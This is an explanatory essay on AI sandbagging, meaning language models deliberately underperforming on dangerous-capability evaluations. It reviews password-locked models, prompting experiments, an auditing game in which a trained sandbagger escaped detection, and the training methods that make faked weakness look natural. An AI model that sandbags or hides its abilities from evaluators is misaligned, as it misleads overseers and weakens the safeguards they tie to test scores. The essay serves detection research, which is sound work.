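# Can evaluators rely on AI models being bad at faking incompetence?

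## The claim that faked weakness gives itself away

Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on an evaluation, either on purpose or because of training. In AI safety, the term refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and especially to their results on dangerous-capability evaluations. These evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks. A low score suggests the model is less dangerous, so the developer, and conceivably the model itself, has a reason to want one.

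In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) defined sandbagging for this field as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, and ran the first tests of it. They instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, to fail questions on dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular skills until a password appeared in the input, and could get models to aim for a specific score. But they reported only "mediocre success" when they trained a model to give the answers a weaker model would give.

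The hope that evaluators can spot faked weakness comes from findings like that last one. If models are bad at faking incompetence, an evaluator who knows the signs could still trust a low score that shows none of them.

### What a low score decides

Developers have tied decisions to these tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This rule has already led to delays. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. If Astra had done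 poorly on the same tests, the framework would have required much less of OpenAI.

Using a low score to justify lighter safeguards assumes that the model tried, which is easy to overlook. A high score requires no such assumption, because a model that solves a problem without leaked answers or other cheating has shown that it can. A low score shows only that the model did not solve the problem on that occasion, with that prompt and those tools.

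Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, describe this as the difference between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the skill. For translating French words into English, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

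Evaluators therefore work hard on elicitation, which uses prompting, tooling or training to bring out a model's best performance. According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers requires elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

### Other reasons for a low score

A model may score low because it cannot do the task, which is the explanation a developer hopes for. Sandbagging is only one of the other possible explanations.

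Refusal is the most visible of these. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, so a model may decline a question it could have answered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, well under the 80% line that OpenAI takes from expert performance. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The higher score is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. But a reader who saw only the lower score would have been reassured that Astra fell below the 80% line.

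Under-elicitation is when a model scores low because it was tested poorly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the largest budget. The playbook also warns of broken tasks that no model could pass, such as those with missing files or a wrong answer key.

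A sandbagged answer looks like an honest attempt, so an evaluator cannot count such answers and correct for them the way OpenAI did with the refusals. Because the shortfall comes from the model, a bigger budget or better tools may not reduce it.

A model's test score can understate its ability even if the model isn't scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several other ways this can happen. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only hides it. Training that stops a model from refusing openly may leave it underperforming quietly. Or a bad actor may train a model to pass the tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. These cases pose much the same problem for an evaluator, because the model has an ability that its score doesn't reflect. Words like "faker" can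 cover all of them without implying anything about what goes on inside the model.

### What a faker has to get right

Psychologists have dealt for decades with patients who exaggerate memory loss. Clinicians catch a few of them with forced-choice tests, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the same logic to AI models. Someone who truly cannot tell which of two pictures they saw earlier will guess, and will be right about half the time. Over 100 such items, a guesser scores 30 or below roughly once in 25,000 attempts, so a patient who scores 30 has almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Scores this low are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

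The claim about AI models extends this thought from one telltale sign to a whole performance. Failing is easy. Failing as a weaker model fails is a demanding task, and a faker has to do all of the following:

1. Know the right answer, or enough about it to steer away from it.
2. Recognise when to fail, which means telling the dangerous questions apart from harmless ones on which a poor showing would look odd.
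3. Miss by a plausible amount. A model that writes good software and scores zero on school biology invites questions.
4. Make plausible mistakes, of the kind that a model with less knowledge would make.
5. Do so consistently over many runs. Real gaps in knowledge stay put, whereas a faker has to decide afresh each time where to hold back, as *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) argues.
6. Leave no trace in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts and that evaluators can often read.

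This is a decent argument, because one slip is enough to expose the faker. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the six demands, it would meet all of them only 53% of the time.

Some support also comes from education researchers, who have no interest in deception but want models that can stand in for struggling pupils. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes how a model told to act as a weak student still shows its own competence. Cacioli tested three small models and found that two of them could avoid the right answer when told to pick the least likely option, yet largely ignored a plain instruction to underperform. Evidently a model can have the knowledge needed to fake incompetence without using it to do so.

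The multiplication makes the claim look stronger than it is, though, because the demands are not independent. A model that has learned to copy one particular weaker model may get the amount, the mistakes and the consistency right together. A model that can answer without writing out any reasoning has no chain of thought that could reveal the faking. Each demand also matters only if someone runs the matching check, so a model has very little to get right when the evaluator looks only at the total score.

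### What a believable low score has to match

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the middle demands measurable. They compare the suspect model with a reference model they know to be weaker and honest, in their case a smaller one from the same family. To be believable, a low score has to match the reference model's total score, difficulty profile and error distribution.

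The total is the share of questions that the model gets right. The difficulty profile is how accuracy falls from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose a weak reference model gets 90% of the easy third of a test right, 50% of the middle third and 10% of the hard third. Its total is 50%. Now take a strong model that could answer every question correctly but deliberately gets every second one wrong, regardless of difficulty. It scores 50% on each third, so its total is also 50%, but it gets far more hard questions right than a model with that total would be expected to. To find out which questions are hard, Gan and colleagues gave all the questions to six openly available models at two settings each. They then fitted a curve from the theory of exam design, in which the chance of a right answer rises as a respondent's ability passes the question's difficulty.

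A model's error distribution is how often it gives each wrong answer. Gan and colleagues look only at questions that the strong model answers correctly at full strength, so that its mistakes on them reflect withheld ability.

A multiplication problem illustrates this last comparison. Asked for 47 × 36, a strong model answers 1,692. A weak model might answer 1,652, because it worked out that 6 × 7 is 42 and then forgot to carry the 4. A clumsy faker might answer 1,693. Ordinary slips in long multiplication don't produce that number, and the easiest way to get it is to find the right answer and add one. One such reply is weak evidence of faking, since small models also make strange mistakes, but forty replies that were each one above the right answer would be much stronger evidence.

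A match on all three counts would still not prove that the model was honest, because a perfect imitation of a weak model would also pass. Gan and colleagues measure whether a pattern of failures looks natural compared with a given reference, and they make no claim about intent.

### Two readings of "can be relied on"

How far evaluators can rely on models being bad at faking weakness depends on which claim they need. One claim is that today's models usually get caught when they fake weakness, which experiments can settle for the models and checks that researchers have tried. A much stronger claim is that any model that fakes weakness will get caught. A safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) needs something close to the stronger claim if it relies on a low score, because the main concern is a model that fakes well.

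No number of caught fakers can establish that faked weakness gives itself away, either, because a model that faked successfully would be recorded as genuinely weak. The known cases therefore include only fakers that failed. After instructing Astra to underperform and hide it, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

### Models built to fail

To find out how well a check works, researchers need models whose true ability they know, and they seldom know this for ordinary models. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is a shortfall relative to a model's capability, which may be unknown. Greenblatt and colleagues add that researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that ordinary prompting failed to bring out.

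Researchers therefore build their own "model organisms", models they deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can test detection methods against a known truth. For sandbagging, they usually use a password-locked model, which performs badly unless its input contains a set string or format. Greenblatt and colleagues, who introduced this approach, train a strong model on two sets of examples together. One set pairs ordinary questions with a weak model's answers, and the other pairs questions of the same kind, plus a password, with a strong model's answers. The trained model then answers like the weak model until the password appears. In one of their experiments, a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned to write code about as badly as a model with 1 billion.

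If a model's score rises when the password is entered, the model already had the ability, which an evaluator in the field has no such way to confirm. Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote rules to keep this test fair. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, and the increase had to be repeatable and statistically significant. The password could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. They also included harmless models, so that a check could not succeed by flagging every model. Each harmless model could score at most five points below the model it came from.

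When researchers know which models or answers are honest, they can calculate a check's false-positive rate, the share of honest ones it wrongly flags. They can also calculate its AUC, which measures how well it separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Both measures apply to black-box checks, which use only a model's outputs, and to white-box checks, which use its weights or activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works).

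A password-locked model is still a stand-in, and it can make faked incompetence look either harder or easier to counter than it is. It follows a policy that somebody trained into it and doesn't need to reason about when to fail, so its chain of thought doesn't show that it is faking. Taylor and colleagues think this may make it harder to detect than a model that learned to underperform by accident. But Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good demonstrations are often enough to unlock a password-locked model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal might be harder to unlock.

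## How well models play weak when they are told to

Researchers train password-locked models to underperform, but they can get an ordinary model to try with only a prompt. The result shows how well models can fake incompetence without being trained to. Researchers can also run the same model without the request to see what it could have scored.

### Asking for a particular score

Gan and colleagues gave models about 250 four-option reasoning questions and asked them to answer a stated percentage correctly. They sent each question separately and told the model to decide each time whether to answer correctly, and not to reveal that it had been asked to do this. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by two leading commercial models and a small open one, Qwen3.5-4B.

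| Share requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.902 |
| 80% | 0.980 | 0.968 | about 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.980 | 0.916 | about 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.224 | 0.128 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.052 | 0.012 | not tested |
| 20% | 0.012 | not tested | not tested |

Claude scored slightly higher when asked to score 60% than when given no target. Its score fell sharply when the target was 40%, and at 20% it got only 3 of 250 questions right, when guessing would have got about 60. A score that far below chance is a warning sign that a model is underperforming on purpose. The small model's score hardly changed with any of the targets.

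Much of this may be because Gan and colleagues asked the questions one at a time. A model that sees only one question can't count how many it has already missed, so to score 60% it would have to answer each one wrong at random, with a probability of about 40%. A model that always does whichever is likelier will get nearly everything right when the target is above half and nearly everything wrong when it is below. Claude's scores look a lot like that. Gan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the collapse shows that models struggle to coordinate hundreds of separate answers, and is little evidence about whether they can write a convincing wrong answer. A model that saw the whole test at once would find it easier to hit the target.

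### Asking for a beginner

The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the number in it. GPT-5.6 scored 0.976 when Gan and colleagues told it to imitate a language model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the same when they told it to give quick gut answers. Its score fell to 0.320 when they told it to answer as a beginner student who often gets things wrong.

Gan and colleagues call this drop natural-looking because the answers did not cluster on one letter. GPT-5.6 chose A 65 times, B 73 times, C 50 times and D 62 times. An even spread is fairly thin evidence, since random guessing would also produce one and would score about 0.25. The researchers did not report whether GPT-5.6 missed the questions that real beginners or weaker models miss. Its score of 0.32 was also well below the 0.51 scored by the weakest real model in their comparison group, which has only 0.6 billion parameters.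 An evaluator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt such a low score from a leading model.

Smaller models responded much less to this kind of request. Qwen3.5-4B's score dropped only from 0.902 to 0.835 when it played the beginner. Cacioli told three small models to answer as a struggling undergraduate, and they mostly scored about as well as usual. One, Phi-3.5-mini, improved in physics from 25.7% to 33.5%, though that may be partly luck because there were fewer than 200 questions.

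GPT-5.6 did not play weak at all when Gan and colleagues asked it to imitate a weak model, but it did after one more prompt. Had they stopped at the first request, they would have recorded a model that could not play weak. So a model may be able to fake weakness even if it doesn't do so when asked. Researchers may have asked badly, or the model's training to be accurate may have overridden the request. Prompting experiments can show that a model is able to underperform in some way, but not that it is unable to.

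### The competence paradox

Education researchers who use models to simulate pupils offer independent evidence. Trainee teachers can practise on a simulated pupil, and exam writers can try out questions on one before real pupils see them.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the central difficulty, which is that a model trained to be broadly capable has to behave like a person who knows only part of the subject. A beginner makes mistakes because they lack the expert's method, but a model can't "unknow" that method, which keeps shaping what it writes even when it plays a novice. Yuan and colleagues argue this rather than show it experimentally, but they turn it into requirements that researchers can test.

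Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied a simulated third grader named Raphael, who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one. He works out 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. To meet Yuan and colleagues' requirements, a model playing Raphael has to make this mistake wherever it applies. Its other errors must follow from what Raphael doesn't know and stay the same across similar questions and through a long conversation. It also has to get right what Raphael can do, such as 18 − 9. In one exchange, a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's method gives 315, but the model correctly answered 295.

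Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 1,198 Norwegian primary-school pupils, who had correctly answered an average of 68.7% of questions about short texts. For each pupil, they prompted a model to answer the same questions as a typical 10- to 11-year-old would, adding that the student might not always answer correctly. Six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Their scores were bunched so tightly near the top that random guessing reproduced the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models did. Using a Norwegian prompt made almost no difference for the two models tested.

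They then told the same two models how many mistakes to make, by describing a below-average reader who gets 65–70% of questions right. Llama-3.3-70B mostly did not follow this instruction and stayed about 28 points away from the real pupils' average. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within about 7 points, far closer than the larger Gemini model came to its targets in Gan and colleagues' test. But its difficulty profile was wrong, because it did not miss the same questions as the pupils. The correlation between what was hard for the simulated pupils and what was hard for the real ones was only 0.34, compared with about 0.90 between two separate groups of real pupils.

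Taking information away did bring the scores down. Balog and Bakken had each model note down at most four facts from the text, removed the text, and made the model answer from its notes. The two models then came within 4 points of the pupils' average. This took much less acting, because the models no longer had everything they needed to answer. The result supports Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis that models score too high when playing children because they still have the knowledge. A model trying to fail a dangerous-capability test doesn't have this help, because the relevant knowledge is in its weights.

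Xu and colleagues studied 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, in which human reviewers had marked 488 breaches of the pupil's assigned knowledge. The most common kind was knowledge leakage, where the pupil uses a fact or method it was not supposed to know. It made up 37% of the breaches in a first-grade addition task, 67% in Raphael's subtraction task and 55% in a fifth-grade science task. In a further 8 to 12%, the pupil noticed a mistake it was supposed to be unaware of, or learned something it was not supposed to learn. The researchers chose these conversations because each contained at least one breach, so the figures can't show how often models slip. When the models did slip, they revealed too much ability more often than too little, which is what an evaluator would hope for.

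Longer conversations seem to make slips more likely. Xu and colleagues took moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked knowledge and asked it the teacher's question again. In the subtraction task, it broke character 62% of the time when it saw the question alone, and about 90% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. Some of that increase may come from the model copying earlier slips in the conversation. When the model wrote its own side of the conversation afresh, the rate was 70%. The science task showed the same pattern at lower rates. Many dangerous-capability tests now run over many steps, and if this result carries over, a model faking incompetence would be more likely to slip in those tests than on a list of separate questions.

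### Whether stronger models are better at it

An evaluator in late 2026 is testing models stronger than most of those in these experiments, so it matters whether models get better at playing weak as they become more capable. Balog and Bakken conclude that greater capability makes the imitation less realistic, while Xu and colleagues find that more capable models generally leak less knowledge. The models were asked to do quite different things in the two studies, which may explain why these findings appear to conflict.

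Balog and Bakken's main prompt gave the model an age and a school grade and left it to work out what such a child would get wrong. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. The weaker Gemini model scored 97.2% and the stronger one 98.5%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%. These gaps are small, and all the scores are close to perfect. If none of the models is playing the part, the gaps mostly reflect how often each model misreads a question by accident. The sample of pupils is large, and the finding that a vague request to act like a child barely lowers a model's score is solid. But the study provides little evidence about whether stronger models are worse actors.

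The prompts in Xu and colleagues' study were far more detailed. They listed what the pupil had mastered, which misconceptions to keep, and in places the exact words to use. The researchers tested whether models stuck to that list in conversation. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.5, running GPT-5.5 both with and without high reasoning effort. High effort slightly reduced GPT-5.5's breaches on single questions but increased them in conversations.

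This comparison is biased against GPT-5.3-chat because the replayed cases were all ones it had failed, so almost any other model would be likely to look better. That bias does not affect the ranking of the other models. Four AI judges decided whether each answer broke the pupil's profile, and one of them, GPT-5.5, was helping to grade its own answers. When people checked about 200 answers on which at least three judges had agreed, they reached the same verdict 81% of the time.

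The two findings can both be true. Stronger models may be better at following a detailed description of someone's weakness, yet hardly change their behavior when the request is vague. A model that decided on its own to fake weakness would have to come up with such a description itself. Neither study shows how well it would do that, because the models tested were playing a part for a user and had no motive to hide what they could do.

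*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a skill that a faker would need, which is judging how hard exam questions are for people. The study compared the judgments of 21 models and model settings with the results of real test-takers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation, the average was 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, and Li and colleagues conclude that scaling models up does not reliably help. But their results also contain some evidence that scale helps, because the larger model did better in all five cases where they tested a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31 and GPT-4o scored 0.40.

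They also found that models agreed with one another about difficulty more than they agreed with people. This is a problem for anyone trying to simulate pupils, but it could help a model pass for a weaker one, because the model would need to know what weaker models find hard rather than what children find hard.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of imitating particular people by predicting the next moves of 30 individual chess players, including their mistakes. GPT-5.4, a strong general model that was only prompted, predicted the player's actual move 23% of the time. Maia2, which was trained to predict human chess moves, was right 45% of the time, and simulators that Yang and colleagues trained partly on each player's own games reached 51%.

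The evidence gives some reason to expect stronger models to be better at playing weak when the instructions are precise, and it doesn't support a general rule that they are worse. Evaluators shouldn't count on the next model being as bad at faking incompetence as the last.

### Saying it and doing it

An experiment from March 2026 came closer to giving models a motive. The researchers wrote a prompt warning that a good score would cause the model to lose its abilities, but this warning had almost no effect. They then had a program rewrite the warning repeatedly, keeping the versions that lowered scores most. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple multiple-choice arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0%.

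The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so the researchers could compare a model's stated plan with its answer. They looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrote that it meant to fail but then submitted the right answer.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 4% | 8% |
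| School maths word problems | 42% | 24% |
| General knowledge and academic subjects | 78% | 42% |
| Writing short programs | 63% | 0% |

On the first three tasks, both models were best at deliberately failing arithmetic and worst at deliberately failing knowledge questions. Sometimes a model's answer did not match its plan. GPT-4o-mini announced a wrong option on a statistics question and then submitted the right one, and on a programming task a model described the bug it would add and then submitted a program without it. On programming, Llama-3.3-70B carried out its stated intent every time and its accuracy fell to zero, while a third model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lost only 0.6 percentage points. So an evaluator can't assume that a type of task is safe from sandbagging just because one model failed to sandbag on it.

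In 99.3% of the deliberate failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to underperform, and when the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning from an honest run, the model answered correctly. They found no failure that came entirely from outside the reasoning text. On one set of maths problems, however, a simple keyword search would have missed 21% of the statements, which were phrased so indirectly that only another language model reading the text detected them.

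The researchers' view that this is real strategic behaviour seems too strong. They base it on the models having written about protecting themselves and not about following orders. But the rewritten prompts were full of threats, and at least some named a score to stay under, so a model that was merely going along with its prompt might well have written the same things. The reasoning text revealed the models' plans almost every time, but these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The result is weak evidence about a model that has a reason to keep its plan out of its reasoning or that doesn't need to write the plan down.

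### A small model that was subtler than expected

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had suspected that only larger models could underperform on purpose without making it obvious. In 2025 they prompted Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate a very weak model, and were surprised by how subtly it underperformed. A second AI model, which read the small model's reasoning but not the prompt, became worse at spotting the deliberate mistakes as the questions got harder. On easy questions, the second model could work out the answer itself and notice that something was wrong. It loses that advantage on the questions evaluators care about most, the ones weaker models can't solve.

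This subtlety was limited to the model's written reasoning. On multiple-choice questions that the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the same prompt pushed its score well below chance. A person reading one answer at a time might have found nothing wrong, but the total score would have shown at once that the model was faking.

The same prompt did not get a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to underperform consistently on tasks where it reasoned in writing, so the researchers switched to one that bluntly told it to do badly and did not ask for subtlety. On 78 hacking puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text called a flag, its success rate fell from 46% to 26%. Some of the failures were obviously deliberate, such as submitting the words "Fake flag" as the answer, but most were not. An AI reader separated the sandbagged attempts from the honest ones with an AUC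 of only 0.74, though that figure is rough because there were just 17 sandbagged attempts. The two were hard to tell apart partly because honest failures at these puzzles can look deliberate. A model that has tried everything and found no flag will often make one up.

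## What changes when a model is trained to imitate a weaker one

A model that gets only a prompt has to improvise its weak performance, but training lets it learn from the answers of a real weaker model. Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could still spot the faking in an auditing game, where a red team built models and a blue team tried to identify which were sandbagging. In the main round, the blue team at first judged only one of five models correctly, and the only model it would have deployed was a sandbagger.

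### The rules

Each team had three or four people. For each round, the red team prepared five models and chose the tests. The blue team received the models' weights, their scores and transcripts of everything they had written, but no information about how the red team had made them. It had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging, overall and on each test. To win, it had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

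The blue team had one small model it knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B, to compare with the suspect models. It was not allowed to compare the suspect models with each other or try to find out which public models the red team had started from. These rules put it in the position of an outside evaluator testing a single new model. A developer testing its own model would know more, so the game was harder than some real evaluations.

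### The practice round

The teams began with a practice round, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours and the red team made only a token effort. The three honest models were public models that the red team had not altered.

Tarun, one of the two sandbaggers, was trained to fail at programming. Its training examples were programs written by other models, which were told to make subtle, plausible mistakes, like those of a beginner or a weaker model, and to avoid arbitrary or suspicious ones. Tarun still made arbitrary or suspicious mistakes. It subtracted one from a variable for no reason, dropped the last row of a table before returning it, and rounded to one decimal place when the task asked for two. It also beat Llama-3.1-8B by about 30 percentage points on hacking puzzles but scored about the same on programming. The blue team put the probability that Tarun was sandbagging at 91%.

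The other sandbagger, Beren, had learned from real mistakes made by weaker models. The blue team was much less sure about it, settling on 49% when it needed 90%. Beren still gave some strange answers, such as that ice is a mixture of gases. This may be because the red team left the weaker models' right answers out of the training examples, so Beren could learn how weak models fail but not that they usually get easy questions right.

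### The main round

For the main round, the red team trained a new sandbagger, Cedar, to copy Llama-3.1-8B much more closely. Cedar learned to match the probabilities the smaller model gave to each possible next word, which carry more information than the words the smaller model wrote. A second sandbagger, Oak, held back only on hacking puzzles. The red team also gave the three honest models features that might look suspicious. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

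| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests, copying Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles, with the same odd habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91% | 49% |
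| Yew | Honest: Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look like a far larger model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. It got only Oak right, partly by luck. It was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning questions, where Oak was not holding back, than on the hacking puzzles, where it was. Calling every model honest would have got three out of five right. The blue team's figures above 90% probably overstate its suspicions, because the rules rewarded going above 90%, but it was just as wrong in its written verdict, where it was confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

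Without its password, Cedar performed well below its ability. When the researchers entered the password, its score rose from 31% to 58% on the hacking puzzles and from 75% to 90% on the reasoning questions.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team changed its verdict on the model. The team also cleared Maple, but it ran out of time to do the same training on the hacking puzzles and wrongly cleared Oak. Its score was two out of five.

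### Why a copy is harder to spot

A capable model told to fail has to work out what a good answer would look like and then spoil it. The deliberate error tends to stand out because the work around it is competent. For example, a programmer who could write the rest of one of Tarun's programs would be unlikely to subtract one from a variable for no reason.

A weak model's wrong answers come from genuine mistakes. It misreads the question or loses track halfway, and the rest of its answer follows from that mistake. Cedar's training gave it this kind of failure to copy. One question listed a clarinet, a couch, a flute, four chairs, five trombones and several other things, and asked how many were musical instruments. With its password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without the password, it made a numbered list that included the chairs, though it noted that they were not instruments, and gave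 the last number on the list, 8, as the total. Llama-3.1-8B also made a numbered list and answered 6. Both models counted the five trombones as one instrument. Cedar had never trained on this set of questions, so it had learned something more general than a list of wrong answers.

Cedar's imitation of Llama-3.1-8B was far from exact. Cedar scored 14 points higher than the smaller model on the reasoning questions, and it won or drew only 59% of its games of noughts and crosses, compared with 97% for the smaller model. But the blue team found nothing in Cedar's transcripts that looked deliberate. This may be partly because its trusted comparison was Llama-3.1-8B, the model Cedar had learned to copy. That comparison would tend to make Cedar's mistakes look normal, and a different honest model might have been a better guide.

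Changing the prompt did not expose Cedar either. The blue team tried 16 additions to the prompt, including passages from the Bible, a fake administrator's order to stop holding back, and instructions to do badly. The team reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't help an honest model, so a jump in score would be suspicious. But irrelevant texts sometimes raised honest models' scores too, and Cedar improved less than Yew did. After the game, Taylor and colleagues reviewed all the results and found no significant difference between tests where models were sandbagging and tests where they were not.

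The sandbaggers did generally gain more from the prompts than the original models that the red team had started from. An evaluator could rarely use this comparison, because it requires a second version of the model that is about as capable and known to be honest. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reports "very little success" with checks that use only a model's outputs.

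### Honest models that looked suspicious

The blue team's false accusations are as important as its failure to catch Cedar. An evaluator who relies on models being bad at faking incompetence also needs to recognize when a model is really weak, and in this game the blue team often mistook real weakness for faking.

Yew is the clearest case. The red team inserted 300 layers that do nothing into Llama-3.1-8B, which made it slow to run and raised its parameter count to 73 billion. Yew gave the same answers as the blue team's own trusted model, but the blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 95%. It found some of Yew's behavior suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. The blue team expected a model of that size to perform better, so it mistook ordinary weakness for sandbagging.

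An AI agent that searched the transcripts for the blue team made similar mistakes. It reported strong evidence that Baobab was sandbagging on difficult science questions, partly because Baobab scored almost exactly 50%, which the agent took as a sign that Baobab was deliberately targeting that score. It also pointed to nonsensical arithmetic, such as 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9. Senseless errors had correctly revealed that Tarun was sandbagging in the practice round, but Baobab was just bad at some of these questions.

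Maple won or drew only 5% of its games of noughts and crosses, compared with 97% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the blue team showed it a transcript of a successful game, its score rose to 48%, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. However, the opponent in this test always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the moves in the example. The public model the red team built Maple from was just as bad at the game.

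In the practice round, where the honest models had no such oddities, the blue team gave them probabilities of only 15%, 15% and 30%. The red team designed the oddities to mislead, and most real models won't have features chosen for that purpose. But a new model may well have odd behaviors of its own, and an evaluator won't know in advance which are harmless.

When asked directly, the sandbaggers gave incriminating answers no more often than the honest models. *Did you lie?* (2026) shows that admissions can also be false. In its test, Llama-3.3-70B, the honest public model from which the red team had made both Cedar and Oak, answered 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging and related behaviour. It falsely admitted that it was trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations, that it sandbagged on hacking puzzles, and that it was trained to underperform on certain evaluations. The first two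 admissions describe Cedar and Oak well.

### The right score with the wrong mistakes

Gan and colleagues found that training can leave traces of faking, although Cedar might suggest that it removes them all. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the answers of a smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B, and could then strengthen or weaken the effect of this training.

When the dial was set to give 80% and 60% of the model's original score, the results missed those targets by an average of only 1.9 points on questions not used to set the dial. The same model had hardly reacted when prompted for a particular score.

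The model's mistakes were less convincing. The table compares it with the weaker model it learned from, at a setting where the two scored about the same.

| | Stronger model, turned down | Genuinely weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 75% | 73% |
| Easy questions | 78% | 83% |
| Medium questions | 80% | 87% |
| Hard questions | 41% | 15% |
| Answers on its most common letter | 46% | about 27% |

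The stronger model still answered far too many hard questions correctly, and it had begun to favour the letter D. As Gan and colleagues pushed the score lower, the preference grew until up to 97% of the new errors were D answers. By then the model scored 23.7%, which is the share of questions whose correct answer was D. No ordinary model in the comparison group chose any letter more than 30% of the time.

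The weaker model had spread its answers almost evenly over the four letters, so the trained model did not get its habit of favouring one letter from there. Two Llama models given the same kind of training favoured A instead. Most of the effect came from a constant push towards one letter, which changed the model's answers to questions where it was already nearly undecided. Gan and colleagues suggest that this is an easy way for training to lower a multiple-choice score. The model can lose marks this way without losing the knowledge that the weaker model lacks, which would also explain why it still answered so many hard questions correctly.

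Two people sorted the model's mistakes into categories, such as errors of calculation and of method, and found almost the same mix as in the weaker model's mistakes. This is weak evidence that the mistakes looked natural, because on the same kind of questions the categories barely distinguished the weaker model from a model that was failing in a deliberately crude way, and counting letters was a much better test.

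The model was better at faking when it had to use tools, because it had to answer with a structured command to another program and could not fall back on choosing a letter. It missed its target scores by about 7 points on average, but its mistakes closely resembled the weaker model's. Among the faulty arguments in its commands, 95% had a wrong value and 5% were missing, compared with 89% and 11% for the weaker model. This result is worrying because hacking tests depend on tool use, but it comes from only one family of models. The researchers tried to repeat it with Llama, but the weaker Llama model got only about 5% of the tool tasks right, which left too little to imitate.

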